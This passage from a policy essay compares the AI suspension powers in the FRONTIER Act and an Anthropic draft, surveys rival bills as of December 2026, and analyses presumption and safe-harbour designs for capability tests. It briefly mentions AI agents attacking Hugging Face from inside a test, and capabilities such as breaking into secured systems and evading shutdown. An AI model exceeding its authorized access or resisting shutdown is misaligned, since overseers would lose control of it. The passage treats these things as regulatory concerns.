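| Sources of the harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
| Outside assessors | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Registered with the Commerce Department |
| Referral | Within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
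| Who suspends the model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the department's request |

The most important difference, shown in the last row, is when a judge reviews the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model can be off the market for weeks before that happens. Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge before the model goes offline, which better protects a developer against a mistaken or vindictive official. This may also add little delay in a real emergency, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But a judge with no technical staff would have to weigh an expert dispute very quickly, and a cautious one might refuse to act on the incomplete evidence that early warnings consist of.

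Both proposals would limit the use of other federal powers and would have made the June 2026 order against Anthropic harder to issue. But the FRONTIER Act forbids other federal action against a model only if the grounds include imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who cited the risk of diversion to a foreign army could argue that the ban didn't apply.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. The draft would limit a power that the government has already used against Anthropic. That is a reason to read it carefully, but it doesn't make Anthropic's case for judicial review wrong.

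### Rival proposals, to December 2026

Other proposals in Congress use different triggers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown only after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. An incident is easier to prove than a risk, but by then somebody may already have been hurt. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents began inside a test.

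Of the Senate proposals, Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a trigger based on capability. The bill, which has a companion in the House, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the abilities the bill uses to define superintelligence, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorization, and continuing to run despite human attempts to shut the system down. This resembles Katalina Hernandez's proposal to name precursors of catastrophe. But ordinary coding assistants arguably speed up AI research already, so the list works as a definition of superintelligence only if a model must have several of the abilities to a high degree.

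Senator Maria Cantwell's October plan would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, write risk-based standards, and independent auditors would verify that developers meet them before releasing a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would also have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models, according to Crowell & Moring. An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would send models above 10^26 operations through a testing programme at the Energy Department. These plans would act earlier than the FRONTIER Act's suspension power, but they depend even more on tests that have not yet been written.

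None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and nobody appeared to have introduced Anthropic's draft in Congress. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive, but the full text was still missing ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think voters gave the party a mandate to act on AI, but find it unclear what form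 the effort will take.

### Four designs for one duty

The ways these texts combine numbers and words are hard to compare because the texts also differ in their consequences. The comparison is easier with the virus duty. A legislature that wanted to use Protocol P, with its 60% cut-off, could write that duty in four ways.

- **Protocol alone.** The duty applies to every model that scores at least 60%, and no other evidence counts.
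- **Open standard alone.** The duty applies if the regulator proves, on all the evidence, that the model substantially helps untrained people to produce a listed virus.
- **Rebuttable presumption.** A score of at least 60% counts as proof of danger unless the developer proves the model harmless. If the score is lower, the regulator may still prove danger with other evidence.
- **Safe harbour backed by an open standard.** A score below 60% protects the developer from the duty. If the score is higher, the regulator must prove danger on all the evidence.

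Two invented models show how these differ. Model A scores 55%, but in a large trial it raises novices' success at growing a harmless stand-in virus from 10% to 20%. Model B scores 65%, but novices who use it succeed no more often than those who don't.

| Design | Model A: 55%, doubles success | Model B: 65%, no uplift | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol alone | Released | Held back | The regulator has to prove only the score |
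| Open standard alone | Held back | Released | The regulator has to prove danger |
| Rebuttable presumption | Held back | Held back until the developer presents the trial, then released | On the regulator for A, on the developer for B |
| Safe harbour | Released | Released | On the regulator for B; for A, no proof of danger would count |

The protocol alone gives the wrong result for both models. But I chose models with misleading scores to show how the designs differ, so the comparison favors any design that allows other evidence. For a model that scores 90% and triples novices' success, all four designs can lead to the same result, and the protocol is the fastest.

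The table also assumes that somebody has run the trial. By the earlier formula for trial sizes, a 90% chance of detecting Model A's effect requires about 430 participants, and the same chance of ruling out a doubling for Model B requires about 310. At the $50,000 per participant that Righetti proposed, the grants would cost about $21 million and $15 million. Without any trial, both models would probably be released under the open standard, because the regulator couldn't prove anything. The rebuttable presumption would then give the same results as the protocol alone, because the number in a presumption is a default for cases in which nobody has better evidence.

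The choice of design affects who has a reason to get evidence from a trial. Under the open standard, Model B's developer doesn't need a trial, and Model A's developer has a strong reason to avoid one. A presumption gives Model B's developer a reason to pay for a trial, and it has the model and the money to do so. A presumption gives Model A's developer no such reason, so the regulator would still need its own budget and the power to demand access.

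Even for Model B, the developer's incentive to run the trial depends on how long the restriction lasts. Righetti's trial takes about three months, and so does the regulator's review of safeguards in the earlier example. The trial results would come too late to avoid the delay, so the developer would do better to submit its safeguards. For a restriction that short, a presumption might work much like the protocol alone. If a ban lasted two years, most developers would run the trial.

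### What a presumption shifts

American merger law has combined an open standard with a numerical presumption since 1963. The Clayton Act sets the standard by forbidding mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The Supreme Court added the presumption in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*. It held that a merger giving one firm an undue share of a concentrated market is presumptively illegal, and found that a share of at least 30% was enough in that case. The merging companies can rebut that presumption with evidence about how the market works.

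*United States v. General Dynamics* (1974) was much like Model B's case. The government challenged a merger of coal companies based on their shares of past production. But one company had already committed most of its reserves under long-term contracts, so it had little coal left to compete with. The Court accepted that the shares overstated that company's strength and allowed the merger. A fixed rule about market share would have made this evidence irrelevant.

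An AI statute would have to specify whether its presumption shifts the burden of persuasion or only the burden of producing evidence. In most federal civil cases, a presumption requires the other side to produce some evidence but does not shift the burden of persuasion. If Congress said nothing more, Model B's developer might only need to present a small, plausible trial, and the regulator would then have to prove danger as if there had been no presumption. If the statute put the burden of persuasion on the developer, a trial too small to rule out a doubling would not be enough. The EU's AI Act goes further than the American default, because a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can rebut the presumption only with arguments strong enough to show that the model is an exception.

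A presumption is worth having only if the rebuttals are fairly accurate. In the earlier example of 100 models, the easy test caught all ten dangerous ones and 50 harmless ones, and the errors cost $500 million. Suppose that the test now creates only a presumption that a model is dangerous, that each of the 60 developers spends $2 million on a trial to rebut it, and that 40 of the harmless models are cleared. The ten harmless models still held back cost $100 million, and the trials cost $120 million. If one dangerous model is also cleared, at a cost of $200 million, the total is $420 million, which is less than the original $500 million. If two are cleared, the total is $620 million, and the legislature should have kept the test without rebuttals.

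### Where to put a safe harbour

The safe harbour looks bad in the table because it shields Model A, and it would also protect a developer that games the test. Its advantage is that a company whose model scores below the threshold knows it can launch, even if an official later interprets "substantially" differently.

Much of the trouble comes from using 60% both as the score that raises suspicion and as the score below which suspicion is unreasonable. The two thresholds can differ. If the safe harbour ended at 20%, Model A would fall outside it and the regulator could use the trial, while very weak models would still escape the duty easily. A legislature could also make the protection depend on a well-run test, so that a developer would lose it by eliciting too little of the model's capability.

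Drafters have proposed safe harbours based on something other than a score. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that Fathom supported, would have given developers some protection in lawsuits if a private body had certified their models. The FRONTIER Act protects the verifiers instead. A victim can sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and a verifier that complied with its legal obligations can't be found to have committed such misconduct. This may attract more organizations to the work, since few could insure themselves against a catastrophe, but a verifier then risks little from a careless approval beyond losing its licence.

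### Regulating the company

Some scholars would avoid much of this by regulating large developers as companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose covering companies whose spending on AI research and development exceeds a threshold, such as $1 billion a year. Regulators would then look at how each company handles risk across its business, including models it never releases.

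Using a company's spending to decide whether a law covers it has advantages. A company knows what it spends, and can't easily lower the figure by choosing a different checkpoint or leaving a tool out of a test. Spending also remains a useful measure when developers shift their effort from training to longer reasoning. And a supervisor who sees the whole company might notice that two of its models are dangerous only in combination, which testing each model separately would miss.

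Spending is still a proxy, and a small company can do dangerous work cheaply. A start-up that retrains a published model on virology data might spend a few million dollars. The FRONTIER Act handles this case better than a pure spending test would, because its compute figure for a modified model includes the original training. The start-up would probably count as a frontier developer, and the Secretary could suspend its model. But the start-up would have no verifier, so the Secretary would have to learn of the danger from someone else.

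Regulating companies also gives an official no basis for deciding which model to stop. Suppose a very large developer has the same spending, safety framework and verifier when it releases Model A and when it releases Model B. To block A but allow B, the regulator needs a finding about what each model can do, so it must again choose a score, a standard in words or some combination of them.

Bank regulation has the same limit. American supervisors watch large banks continuously, but they still need legal grounds to close one. Under one fixed test, a regulator must normally close a bank or take other strong action within 90 days of its tangible equity falling to 2% of its assets or less. Silicon Valley Bank's published accounts showed it far above that threshold when depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023. California's regulator closed it on the broader grounds that it was insolvent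 and short of cash. Supervisors had known about some of the bank's weaknesses for more than a year but had been slow to make it correct them.
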